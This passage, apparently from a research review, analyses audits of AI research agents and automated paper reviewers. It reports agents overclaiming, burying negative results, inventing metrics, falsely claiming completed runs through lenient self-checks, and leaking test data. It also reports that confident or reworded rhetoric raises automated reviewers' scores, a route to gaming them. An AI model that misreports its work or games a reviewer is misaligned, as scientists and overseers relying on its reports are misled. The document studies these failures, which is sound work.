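Yamada and colleagues list common faults in the system's papers, including naive ideas, incorrect implementations of the main idea, experimental errors, repeated figures and inaccurate citations. They do not list failures presented as successes, but this is only weak evidence that such cases are rare. The team had already found positive spin in a paper from version 1, and these papers were written for a workshop on negative results, where there is little reason to disguise one.

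### Why the studies may differ

| | AutoResearchEval | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 800 | 5, including 2 pilots |
| Effort per run | About 92 steps on average | Up to six days and $3,000 in the main runs |
| Reviewer of the draft | The agent itself, in the same run | A subagent that saw only the PDF, and outside AI tools |
| What the analysts looked for | 45 kinds of failure | Mainly hidden or misrepresented results, plus reasons for poor quality |

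Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. Fei and colleagues recorded a failure whenever an agent left a critical flaw unrepaired, even if the report disclosed it. Under that rule the table paper would probably count as a failure, although Kirgis and colleagues found it honest. Claude Opus 4.8 was used in both studies. It had the fewest failures in AutoResearchEval but still had about 14 per run, so a better model probably explains only part of the difference.

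The working conditions also differed. An agent with days to work and repeated criticism from reviewers who had not written the draft has more chances to withdraw a claim. Kirgis and colleagues also told their agents that expert standards for a leading conference would apply, which may have made the agents more careful. Two research questions, both chosen by the researchers, are too few to show how agents usually behave. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers.

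Finally, the agents had no good way to report an inconclusive experiment. Kirgis and colleagues required a paper and did not let agents abstain, which they think may have pushed the table agent towards its sweeping negative claim. The forecasting agent also had to end with a report, but it could truthfully have written that the LSTM had failed to train and so the comparison had not taken place.

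## How often audits find overclaiming

Estimates of how often agents overclaim vary widely across audits of machine-written research. In the largest audit, a judge recorded overclaiming in 78% of 800 runs. In another, 16% of 135 papers contained misleading comparisons or conclusions, although 84% failed the audit as a whole. Much of the variation comes from what the auditors counted and which judge they used.

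Small inspections can't establish how common the problem is. Beel and colleagues found wrong or invented numbers in four of the seven manuscripts they examined, but that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 18% and 90%.

### AutoResearchEval

In AutoResearchEval, eight combinations of model and harness each attempted 100 research tasks once, for 800 runs in total. Fei and colleagues started with 5,878 papers from nine scientific fields. They dropped those that needed a wet laboratory or unavailable data, and those whose question called for a simple lookup. For each task, they described what researchers already knew and what remained unresolved, and withheld the published answer. Seventy tasks are open-ended, so the agent gets no feedback from the environment on whether it is getting closer. The other 30 have a score to improve.

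Of the 45 kinds of failure that the judge could record, five concern the distance between results and claims.

| Kind of failure | Meaning, after the paper's appendix | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaiming and selective narrative | The agent exaggerates its findings and conceals negative results or failed attempts | 78.1% |
| Method–conclusion disconnect | Bold claims have no logical connection to the experimental output | 77.5% |
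| Omission of critical limitations | The agent leaves out, deliberately or carelessly, limitations that invalidate the findings | 62.2% |
| Report–code traceability gap | Claims have no link to any code that ran or to any log | 60.5% |
| Result hallucination | The agent invents metrics, tables or charts | 3% to 36%, depending on the system |

The definition of overclaiming combines exaggeration with concealment, so 78.1% is not the rate of either fault alone. It may leave out reports that exaggerate but disclose every failed attempt, and reports that hide a failed attempt but word their findings modestly. A false headline and a single inflated sentence also count equally toward the figure.

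"Concealing" must have a fairly loose meaning in practice. The judge found concealment in 78.1% of runs, and, as the previous section described, the agents wrote down a critical flaw but left the conclusion unrevised in 82.5%. At least 60.6% of runs must therefore show both faults. In those runs, the agent may have hidden a different problem from those it recorded in its own review. But the judge may also have counted a negative result as concealed if it appeared in the review and not in the abstract, which fits Fei and colleagues' description of agents "burying negative results".

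Some overclaims may also be classified as other kinds of failure. An agent on Gemini 3.5 Flash simulated zinc levels in healthy and cancerous cells, and in its log it repeatedly described increases of 640 and 1,300 times. In its report, the agent gave the normal level as 10 to 100 picomolar, but the simulation's normal level was 0.46. Relative to the range the agent cited, the highest simulated level, 602 picomolar, would be only 6 to 60 times normal. Fei and colleagues use the run to illustrate unchecked data and units, although the agent also greatly overstated the size of an effect. The judge could assign several kinds of failure to one run, so it may have recorded overclaiming there as well.

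Overclaiming was among the ten most frequent failures for each of the eight systems. The rate of invented results varied much more, from three runs in 100 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 to 36 in 100 for Qwen 3.7 Max. Fei and colleagues therefore expect stronger models to invent less but keep making unsupported claims, because nothing requires an agent to check its report against its files before submitting it.

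### How far to trust the AutoResearchEval judge

To test the judge, three experts labelled 50 of the runs by hand. Fei and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of decisions on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge and the experts agreed on 92.1% of decisions about whether a given kind of failure was present, but kappa was only 0.75. These figures imply that chance alone would give about 68% agreement, mainly because most kinds of failure are absent from most runs. The experts reached a kappa of 0.85 among themselves, after five rounds of labelling in which they also refined the categories.

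The experts confirmed 85.4% of the failures the judge recorded, and the judge missed 19.3% of the failures the experts found. If the same rates applied to overclaiming, about 83% of runs would truly contain it (78.1% × 0.854 / 0.807). Judge error alone therefore gives no reason to think the published 78.1% is too high.

This correction is rough because agreement on overclaiming may be lower than average. Agreement could also be lower on fresh runs, since the experts used the same 50 runs to refine the categories.

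The judge recorded about 16 failures per run on average, and its instructions may also have raised this count. It had to write a section on every stage of the research, and a program rejected analyses without enough coverage or depth. These requirements may have led it to keep looking until it had a criticism for every section. However, it had to support each failure with evidence, such as a file name or a line in a log.

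Fei and colleagues also tested a simpler judge, giving Claude Opus 5 only the transcript of each labelled run in a single call. It caught 63.5% of the failures the experts had found, compared with 80.7% for the full judge, and its kappa was 0.53.

### Into the Unknown

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked whether agents could write follow-up papers that a working scientist would accept. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nine agents each attempted all 15, producing 135 submissions. The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and a detailed assignment. They had no time limit and could return to unfinished work up to five times.

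The assignment also included the rules for honest reporting, for example that every number in the paper must trace to a log entry, so the agents knew what the judge would check.

The judge was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine contestants. It graded each submission four times against a list of specific questions, and a submission passed a question if it passed in at least three gradings. Separate sets of questions covered integrity, the completeness of the required files, and the standard the scientist had set. No submission passed all three sets, and 114 of 135 failed on integrity. The table shows the integrity results, and its last four columns give counts out of each agent's 15 papers.

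| Agent | Integrity questions passed | Papers that passed all of them | Papers that passed at least 90% | Papers with false claims of completed work | Papers with misleading comparisons or conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 11 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 4 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 6 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
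| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 0 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 57% | 0 | 0 | 12 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 0 | 0 | 11 | 3 |

These results suggest that unsupported claims may not persist as models get stronger. The judge found no GPT-6 Astra paper that misdescribed what its code did, compared with 11 to 15 such papers for each of the six lowest-ranked agents. AutoResearchEval did not include any of the top three agents, so its finding that all systems overclaim at similar rates may hold only for somewhat weaker models. The two benchmarks also set different tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

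### The effect of strict grading

A paper fails the integrity check if it fails any one question. *Beyond fabrication*, which re-analysed the judge's verdicts, counted 2,376 integrity questions across the 135 submissions, or about 18 each. An agent with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would pass all 18 in about 15% of its papers (0.9^18). With a 98% chance, it would pass all 18 in about 70%.

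Real failures cluster in particular papers, so more of Claude Opus 5.5's papers passed (27%) than this calculation suggests. But the calculation shows how strict grading magnifies differences between agents. GPT-6 Astra passed 98% of its questions and Opus 5.5 passed 90%, but Astra had almost three times as many passing papers.

Strictness accounts for few of the 114 failures, however. Requiring a paper to pass only 90% of the questions, which allows one miss in 18, would raise the number of passing papers from 21 to 31. The six agents without a clean paper missed about six to eight questions per paper, so most of their papers would still fail under any reasonable tolerance.

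Some papers fail over small errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that the judge failed papers that claimed 400 training epochs (passes through the training data) when the logs show 320, or ten seeds when the agent had run nine. These claims are false, but a study with nine seeds could support much the same conclusion as one with ten. Such a paper counts the same in the pass rate as one that invents its main result.

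Two of GPT-6 Astra's four failures don't fit any of the published categories of violation, possibly because a two–two split between gradings counted as a failure.

### How many of the failures are overclaims

Lee and colleagues sorted the violations into seven categories, which overlap because a paper can have several faults.

| Violation | Papers (of 135) |
|---|---|
| Mismatch between the paper and its code | 90 |
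| Numbers that contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| False claims of completed work | 68 |
| Use of held-out data during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 |

Only the misleading comparisons or conclusions, found in 21 papers (16% of all submissions), plainly overclaim what the results show. False claims of completed work, found in 68 papers, exaggerate the study itself, for instance by reporting more runs than took place. If these count too, between 68 and 89 papers (50% to 66%) overclaim, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

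Most of the remaining violations are errors that could make a paper look either better or worse. A number that contradicts the logs may be too high or too low, and a mismatch between a paper's code and its description does not necessarily make the paper look better. The audit's figure of 114 of 135 is therefore not a rate of overclaiming or fabrication.

The integrity questions may also miss overclaims. They mostly compare the paper with the files behind it, so a paper can pass even if it generalises from one material to all materials or offers an explanation its experiments never tested. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that papers failed 52% of the questions about whether the text matched the code, but only 5% of those about selective reporting and 8% about honest treatment of baselines. Selective reporting may be rare in these papers, but inspectors can also easily miss it, as described earlier.

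False claims of completed work can arise without any intention to mislead. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, using the list of experiments in the same script. The program therefore reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started, and the agent continued to rely on that result in later reviews.

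Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions by hand and found such lenient checking in 58 of them. In 34, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in a project on modelling the forces between atoms. After many attempts, its method still needed too much data and did worse than the baseline on three other materials, so the agent wrote the paper around these results. The paper falls short of what the scientist asked for, but it does not overclaim, because it reports these failures.

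### A different judge passes twice as many papers

The scientists who proposed the follow-ups also checked some of the grading. Each read three AI-written papers without knowing which agent had produced them, and the automated verdicts matched all 41 of their judgements about whether a paper had achieved its goal. The scientists were not asked whether a paper matched its logs, so this agreement does not validate the integrity verdicts.

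Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested those verdicts by having another judge, Claude Opus 5.5, grade 30 of the submissions, three or four from each agent, with the official prompt, questions and scoring code. The new judge ran in Claude Code instead of Codex and had different file access, so any difference in grades could come from the setup as well as the model.

GPT-6 Astra, the official judge, had passed six of the 30 papers on integrity, and Claude passed 12. They agreed on 22 papers, and of the other eight, Claude passed seven and GPT-6 Astra passed one. On individual integrity questions they agreed 81% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.38. Each judge was more consistent with itself, matching its own earlier answers on at least 93% of questions in the repeated gradings. Regrading with the same judge therefore reveals little about how much a rate depends on the choice of judge.

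Claude passed five of the six sampled papers that the official judge had passed, and seven of the 24 that it had failed. If these proportions held for all 135 submissions, Claude would have passed about 51 and failed about 84, a failure rate of 62% instead of the headline 84%. This is a crude estimate because it rests on the seven papers that only Claude passed, the sample left out submissions with very large files, and Claude graded most of the papers only once.

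GPT-6 Astra might favour papers by OpenAI models, including its own, but Claude ranked the three groups of agents in the same order, with OpenAI's first.

| Agents | Papers | Integrity questions failed, GPT-6 Astra as judge | Integrity questions failed, Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

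Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's models, by 8.6 points, but the differences in leniency between the groups were not statistically significant. Nobody resolved the disagreements by hand, so it is unclear which judge came closer to a careful person's judgment.

### Beyond the Text

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, examined 188 code repositories from AutoSOTA, an automated system that tries to improve on the best published results in machine learning. Each repository was meant to come with a report. In 92 cases they could not check the claims, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. For the remaining 96, three Claude models proposed possible mismatches between report and code, and three of the researchers checked them and made the final decision. They also inspected repositories in which the models had found nothing.

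An audit of 96 repositories found a mismatch between the code and the report in 28 of them, or 29%. The most common kind, in ten cases, was code that differed substantially from the method described. In seven, test data or labels had leaked into training or tuning. Four repositories used settings other than those reported, and another four lacked part of the described method. The audit found one case of hard-coded results and no invented datasets.

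One report claimed that a new way of processing the input data had cut a model's error in estimating treatment effects from 0.1829 to 0.1539, but the code used a different technique. Running the code may not reveal such a mismatch, because the results can still match the reported numbers. Shen and colleagues reproduced the reported numbers for 33 repositories, and in eight of them the code still did not match the report's description.

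The auditors did not reproduce the reported numbers for the other 63 repositories, but this is weak evidence of overclaiming. One report gave an image quality score of 32.24. A file meant to contain a trained model held a web page instead, so the auditors could not run the whole procedure and obtained only 30.66.

The 92 excluded repositories leave the overall rate very uncertain. The share with a mismatch would be 15% (28 of 188) if none of them had one and 64% (120 of 188) if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but projects with missing files may well be less careful in other ways.

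The same repositories also show how much an automated judge can change a rate. Shen and colleagues ran three automated auditors on them, all using the language model GPT-5.4: their own tool, ReAgent; the coding agent Codex; and a checker they adapted from Luo and colleagues' work. The published accuracy figures imply the following counts.

| Auditor | Repositories flagged (of 96) | Flags that the researchers had confirmed by hand |
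|---|---|---|
| Three researchers, with candidates from Claude | 28 | 28 |
| ReAgent | 39 | 23 |
| Codex | 66 | 19 |
| Checker adapted from Luo and colleagues | 94 | 28 |

An audit using only the last checker would have reported mismatches in 98% of repositories. The checker was not designed for this task, but a reader could not have told from its verdicts that two out of three were false alarms.

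### Why the rates differ

| Audit | Unit | Sample | Judge | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues | Run, with report and files | 800 | Language model with access to all files | Exaggeration together with concealment | 78% |
| Fei and colleagues | Run, with report and files | 800 | Same | Omission of a critical limitation | 62% |
| Lee and colleagues | Paper, with code and logs | 135 | GPT-6 Astra, four gradings | Any integrity question missed | 84% |
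| Lee and colleagues | Paper, with code and logs | 135 | Same | Misleading comparison or conclusion | 16% |
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Paper, with code and logs | 30 of the 135 | GPT-6 Astra | Any integrity question missed | 80% |
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Paper, with code and logs | 30 of the 135 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Any integrity question missed | 60% |
| Shen and colleagues | Repository with report | 96 of 188 | Three researchers | Mismatch between report and code | 29% |

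All these rates count papers or runs with at least one fault, so they rise as the judge checks more of each one. If 2% of a paper's statements are faulty and the faults are independent, a judge that checks ten statements will find a fault in 18% of papers, and one that checks 100 will find one in 87%. The judge in *Into the Unknown* had about 2.4 questions per paper on whether numbers trace to the logs, but the papers Alfaqeeh and colleagues analysed averaged about 147 numerical claims. A judge that checked every numerical claim would almost certainly have failed more papers.

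The audits also define a fault differently. Shen and colleagues looked for contradictions between a report and its code, so a report that described its code accurately but inflated its conclusion would pass. The AutoResearchEval judge also assessed whether the conclusion followed from the experiment, which gives an agent more ways to fail. Broad categories can produce high figures in other studies too. Lee and colleagues cite MLR-Bench, a test of agents on machine-learning research, which found "fabricated or invalidated" results in roughly 80% of coding-agent tasks, though an invalidated result may come from an ordinary programming error.

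The tasks probably matter as well. The AutoResearchEval agents often had to answer a scientific question without suitable data. In one task, the published study had measured how strongly a health indicator predicts when patients fall ill, which requires following them over time. The agent simulated patients who either had heart disease or did not, with no record of when they developed it. An agent without suitable data can only give a modest answer or overclaim. The AutoSOTA repositories are an easier starting point, because a machine-learning method usually comes with a dataset and an agreed metric.

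No audit used a random sample of the machine-written papers that people read. Two audits tested agents on tasks the auditors had chosen, and the third covered only one system. A developer who publishes the best of several attempts, as the AI Scientist team did for its workshop submissions, might remove some faulty papers or favour papers with attractive claims. The rate of overclaiming in published papers could therefore differ from the rates in the table.

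### The missing human comparison

People also present null results as successes. *Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials With Statistically Nonsignificant Results for Primary Outcomes* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) examined 72 reports of medical trials whose main outcome showed no significant effect. It found spin in the conclusions of 42 abstracts (58%) and in 13 titles.

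The gap between this 58% and the 78% from AutoResearchEval does not show that agents are worse. The medical figure covers only trials with a null result, where authors have the most reason to use spin, while the AutoResearchEval figure covers every run whatever its outcome. Journal editors and reviewers also vet trial papers before publication. The human readers had only the published articles, whereas the AutoResearchEval judge could search the logs for failed attempts, so an auditor with that kind of access to the trials might have found more.

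Numerical errors are common in human-written papers too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study that used the program statcheck to recompute about 250,000 p-values from the test statistics printed beside them. About half of the psychology papers contained at least one inconsistency. This figure also counts papers with at least one fault, but it is more comparable to the audits' findings on contradictory numbers than to those on overclaiming, because an inconsistent p-value need not favour the authors.

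A fair comparison would have the same judge apply the same rules to machine-generated and human-written papers. The blind test on alphaXiv, in which the agents' studies outscored similar human preprints, came close to this. But it could not detect omitted runs or numbers that contradict the logs, and these problems make up much of what the other audits found.

Nobody knows how many human-written papers would pass the same check, so the rates in the table can't show whether AI systems overclaim more often than human researchers, or whether an agent like GPT-6 Astra, with 11 clean papers out of 15, does as well as they do.

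*Into the Unknown* is a natural starting point because its agents received the code and data of the 15 original papers, so the judge could put adapted integrity questions to those papers as well. But those papers may lack logs for some runs, and a strict judge would fail a paper for a missing log as readily as for a false claim. Even the agents, which knew which files the judge would expect, left inadequate files or records in 128 of their 135 submissions. The judge would need separate verdicts for claims that the files contradict and claims that it cannot check, just as Shen and colleagues set aside their 92 unverifiable repositories.

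## Whether automated reviewers reward overclaiming

The auditors in the previous section could compare each paper with its code and logs, but an automated reviewer usually sees only the paper. If overclaiming raises the reviewer's scores, a system that uses those scores to choose among its drafts will tend to choose ones that overclaim.

Several teams have rewritten papers to sound more or less certain without changing the results, then measured how much automated reviewers' scores shifted. Another team compared scores for machine-written and human-written papers. There is much less evidence on whether a system that writes to get a high score from a reviewer overclaims more.

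### Confident and cautious versions of the same paper

In *Style over Substance?*, Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used 504 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Half had been accepted and half rejected. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each paper twice, once to sound confident and once to sound cautious. It changed hedges (words that weaken a claim, such as "may") and boosters (words that strengthen one, such as "clearly"), and was told not to change the scope, evidence or meaning of a claim. In a sample passage, a task that the original calls challenging "poses a clear methodological challenge" in the confident version and "appears challenging" in the cautious one.

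Six language models then reviewed every version separately and gave each an overall score from 1 to 10. The team counted a score above 4.5 as acceptance.

| Reviewer | Average score, original | Average score, confident | Average score, cautious | Papers where the confident version scored higher | Papers where the cautious version scored higher | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if cautious |
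|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

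All six models scored the confident versions higher. The wording changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's decision on almost a quarter of the papers, usually in favour of the confident version. Decisions hardly ever changed for Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL, but only because these models score so generously that a drop of half a point still leaves the papers far above the 4.5 cutoff.

The team also rewrote the papers to read as if a native or a non-native speaker had written them. None of the six models significantly preferred either version, so a general preference for polished English does not explain their preference for confident wording. All six models gave the confident versions higher marks not only for clarity but also for soundness, significance and evidence, although the experiments were the same.

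### A penalty for hedging

The cautious versions depart much further from the original papers than the confident ones do. The originals contain 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6. Boosters changed less, from 1.9 per 1,000 words in the originals to 3.2 in the confident versions and 0.7 in the cautious ones.

The gap between the two versions could therefore come from a reward for confidence, a penalty for hedging, or both. Comparing each version's scores with those of the originals helps to separate these explanations. All six models scored the cautious versions significantly below the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals, by 0.07 and 0.12 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the confident versions significantly below the originals, and the other two models showed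 no significant difference. According to the abstract of *Style over Substance?*, reviewers "systematically reward confident rhetoric", but most of the effect looks like a penalty for heavy hedging.

A follow-up with three of the reviewers supports this reading. When Vasu and colleagues added hedges to the confident versions, raising the rate from 0.7 to 7.0 per 1,000 words, all three models gave lower scores. Removing the added boosters from the confident versions lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores but made no significant difference to the other two models' scores. Adding boosters to the cautious versions lowered all three models' scores. A program made these edits by fixed rules, so some sentences may have been clumsy, which may have affected the scores.

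A penalty for hedging could still discourage honest reporting. A paper that rests on one run of each method should include a warning that its gain may be due to chance, and a reviewer that marks it down for the warning favours papers that omit it. But an honest author would need perhaps a dozen extra hedges, far fewer than the roughly 60 in this experiment, so the results do not show whether a dozen would lower a paper's score.

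Hedges can also change what a sentence claims. If a table shows that a method won every comparison but the text says it "may" outperform its rivals, a reviewer might reasonably suspect a problem that the table does not show. On an automated measure of factual consistency with a maximum of 1, the cautious versions scored 0.895 and the confident versions 0.965. Removing hedges and boosters from the cautious versions raised their score to 0.935, so most of the gap comes from the hedges themselves.

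An automated reviewer can agree closely with human scores and still react to wording. On the original papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer to the average human score than individual human reviewers did, yet it preferred the confident versions by about seven to one, the widest ratio of the six. Human reviewers did not score the rewritten papers, and they may well penalise hedging too.

### Novelty, evidence and scope

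Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, tested six aspects of presentation one at a time. They started from 120 ICLR submissions, 20 from each of six bands of human ratings. For each aspect, a language model wrote one version that raised it and another that lowered it. Five reviewer models scored the results under a standard prompt and a stricter one. The table gives the change from the original paper's score, averaged across both rewriting models, all five reviewers and both prompts.

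| Aspect | Pushed up | Pushed down | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence: how strongly the text stresses comparisons and patterns in the results | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Novelty: how assertively the text states its claims and their novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Scope: how broadly the text frames its findings | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Contributions: how clearly the text signposts them | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
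| Technical register: how formal the explanations are | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Vocabulary and syntax: how sophisticated they are | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

The reviewers responded most strongly to three aspects that are close to what overclaims inflate: the size of an effect, its superiority over earlier work, and its scope. They responded much more weakly to the other three. Fancier vocabulary made practically no difference.

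This experiment measures every change against the original, so it shows a reward for bold wording as well as a penalty for cautious wording. For novelty and scope, cautious wording lowered scores about twice as much as bold wording raised them, while for evidence the two effects were about equal. Drawing attention to favourable comparisons therefore seems to raise scores more than adding words like "clearly".

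The results also depend on which model writes and which one reviews. When Claude Opus 4.8 stressed the evidence, scores rose by an average of 0.32 points under the standard prompt and 0.56 under the strict one. When GPT-5.5 followed the same instruction, they rose by 0.08 and 0.19. As a reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5 scored the toned-down versions about 0.3 to 0.4 points lower on average, while GPT-5.5 hardly reacted. *Style over Substance?* likewise found that an earlier Claude Sonnet reacted strongly and GPT-5.5 weakly.

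Asking for a stricter review lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but did not consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to wording. A system that ranks its drafts would get much the same ranking from a strict reviewer as from a mild one.

Li and colleagues told the rewriting models to stay within what the results supported, for example to broaden the scope only as far as the evidence allowed. The automatic checks covered citations, labels, equations, code and similar fixed elements, but not whether a bolder sentence still matched the data. Some of the rewrites may therefore have overclaimed, and the average scores don't separate those from the rest.

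Low original scores tended to rise after rewriting, and high ones tended to fall. This may be partly regression to the mean, since a paper that scored low partly through bad luck will usually score higher on a second review even if it is unchanged. Comparing the two directions of rewriting avoids this problem because both start from the same paper.

### Rewriting without a fixed direction

Scores also rise when there are no limits on what the rewriting model may change. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 60 ICLR papers without new experiments. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale across 24 combinations of prompt, writer and reviewer.

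The rewritten papers contained more emphasis words, such as "strong" and "robust", but also more hedges, such as "may" and "suggests". Hedging therefore does not always lower a score, at least when other changes accompany it. The increase could fit the results of Vasu and colleagues if hedges lower scores only when they are conspicuous.

Some of the edits went beyond style and added interpretations that the experiments did not support. Baumann and colleagues did not measure how much of the gain came from these overclaims, so their result shows that papers with new overclaims can score higher, but not that the overclaims raised the scores.

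Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, found that rewriting abstracts faithfully raised automated scores more than overclaiming did. The difference was clear with one reviewer model and smaller with another. If that holds more widely, a system could raise its scores by describing its results better, without exaggerating them.

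### Scores for machine-written papers

A reviewer could also favour machine-written papers as a group, whatever they claim. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by simulating a conference. For each of 100 real ICLR submissions on ten topics, a writing agent produced a rival paper from the submission's keywords. A reviewing agent running on the language model DeepSeek-R1 then played the three reviewers, the authors replying to them, and the area chair, who weighs the reviews and makes the final judgment.

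| | Human-written papers | Machine-written papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (out of 10) | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Higher score within a pair | 26% | 66% |
| Accepted (score of at least 6) | 49% | 78% |

The remaining 8% of pairs were ties. The same patterns appeared when GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 were the reviewers. The two AI judges in the alphaXiv experiment also preferred papers by agents, even though they scored papers on how well claims matched the evidence.

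The machine-written papers in this simulation report experiments that never took place. Running them would have taken too long, so the writing agent predicted the results and then analysed its predictions. These results are all fabrications by the definition in the first section. The reviewing agent saw only the finished papers, so it had no direct way to find this out. It accepted 78 of the 100 papers in the first round and the rest after at most two rounds of revision.

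This design makes the preference harder to interpret. A model that predicts its own results can make them more favourable and tidier than real experiments would, whereas the human authors had to report what their experiments produced. Some of the higher scores may therefore reflect better-looking results rather than a preference for machine-written prose. That would still be a problem for anyone who relies on such a reviewer to catch fabrication.

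Style seems to account for part of the gap. Li and colleagues had a language model polish human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content. With 40% of the text polished, the average score rose by 0.25 points, from 5.69 to 5.94, which is almost as large as the 0.27 gap between the two groups in the table. The machine-written papers were also shorter and used a more varied vocabulary, and polishing shifted most of these measures in the same direction.

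### What human readers preferred

LLM-REVal tested whether people agreed with its automated reviewer by giving annotators 15 pairs of papers, each matching a human-written paper with a machine-written one on the same keywords. The automated reviewer had given the machine-written papers an average score of 6.5, against 5.68 for the human-written ones. The annotators judged the human-written paper better in 56.7% of cases and the machine-written one better in 33.3%.

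The comparison shows a real disagreement but probably exaggerates its usual size, because the team chose the 15 pairs with the widest gaps in automated scores. The automated reviewer's errors are likely to be unusually large in such pairs, just as the best of many runs is usually a lucky one. A random selection of pairs would have been a fairer test.

The sample is also small. The percentages fit 17 and 10 out of 30 judgments, which would be two per pair. If the annotators had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. So the result does not establish that people prefer the human-written papers, but it does suggest that they do not share the automated reviewer's strong preference for the others.

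The reviewing agent agreed moderately with human committees when it judged only human-written papers. On a separate set of 100 ICLR submissions, half accepted and half rejected, it predicted the decision correctly 73.7% of the time, and its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.50. A developer who validated a reviewer only on human-written papers would think it worked reasonably well, and could miss how it behaves on papers from an AI scientist system.

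### Papers about risks and limitations

Automated reviewers might also undervalue papers that report problems. In the LLM-REVal simulation, 5% of the human-written papers were still below the threshold after five rounds of revision. The real ICLR reviewers had scored these papers about 5 out of 10, and ICLR 2024 had accepted one of them.

Human-written papers with low automated scores dealt unusually often with bias, risks, adversarial attacks and limitations. As the number of negative keywords in the abstract rose, scores fell for human-written papers but rose for machine-written ones, whose abstracts kept a positive tone however many such words they contained. Li and colleagues conclude that the automated reviewer gives lower scores to papers on critical subjects when they frame those subjects negatively.

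This suggests that a paper could score higher by describing a weakness as an opportunity. But the evidence is a correlation across papers that also differ in quality and topic. Papers about risks may score lower for some other reason, for example because they tend to analyse existing methods rather than propose new ones. A stronger test would compare two versions of the same paper, one with each framing, as the rewriting experiments did for confidence.

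A paper on a negative subject doesn't necessarily report a negative result. A study of bias in language models, for example, can find a large and significant effect. None of the experiments on automated reviewers compared an honest report of a null result with a report that presented the same result as a success. At most, they show that cautious wording and negative framing tend to go with lower scores, which doesn't establish that automated reviewers reward the misreporting described in the section on negative results.

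### Real gains from revision

An automated review can also improve a paper. After the first round of the simulation, an agent used the automated reviews to revise the papers that had scored below 6. The average score rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for the machine-written papers and from 5.66 to 6.02 for the human-written ones.

To check whether these gains were genuine, annotators compared 22 machine-written papers before and after revision. The reviews had raised 230 issues, 56 of which no change to the text could have resolved. The revisions made real improvements on 81 of the other 174 (47%), which is about a third of all the issues raised.

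The rise in scores can't be attributed to these improvements alone. The agent revised only papers below the threshold, so regression to the mean would raise their scores a little on a second review even without revision. The team didn't re-review any unrevised papers for comparison. The annotators judged whether a passage had improved on a given point, not whether the paper's claims had become more or less accurate. A paragraph that answers a reviewer's question about robustness can read better and still overstate the results.

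### Where scores enter a system

An automated reviewer's preferences affect what a system writes only if its scores are used for something. Version 1 of The AI Scientist reviews a paper only after finishing it, so the score can influence later ideas but not the wording of that paper. For version 2, people, not the automated reviewer, chose which papers to submit to a workshop, partly based on whether the code implemented the idea correctly.

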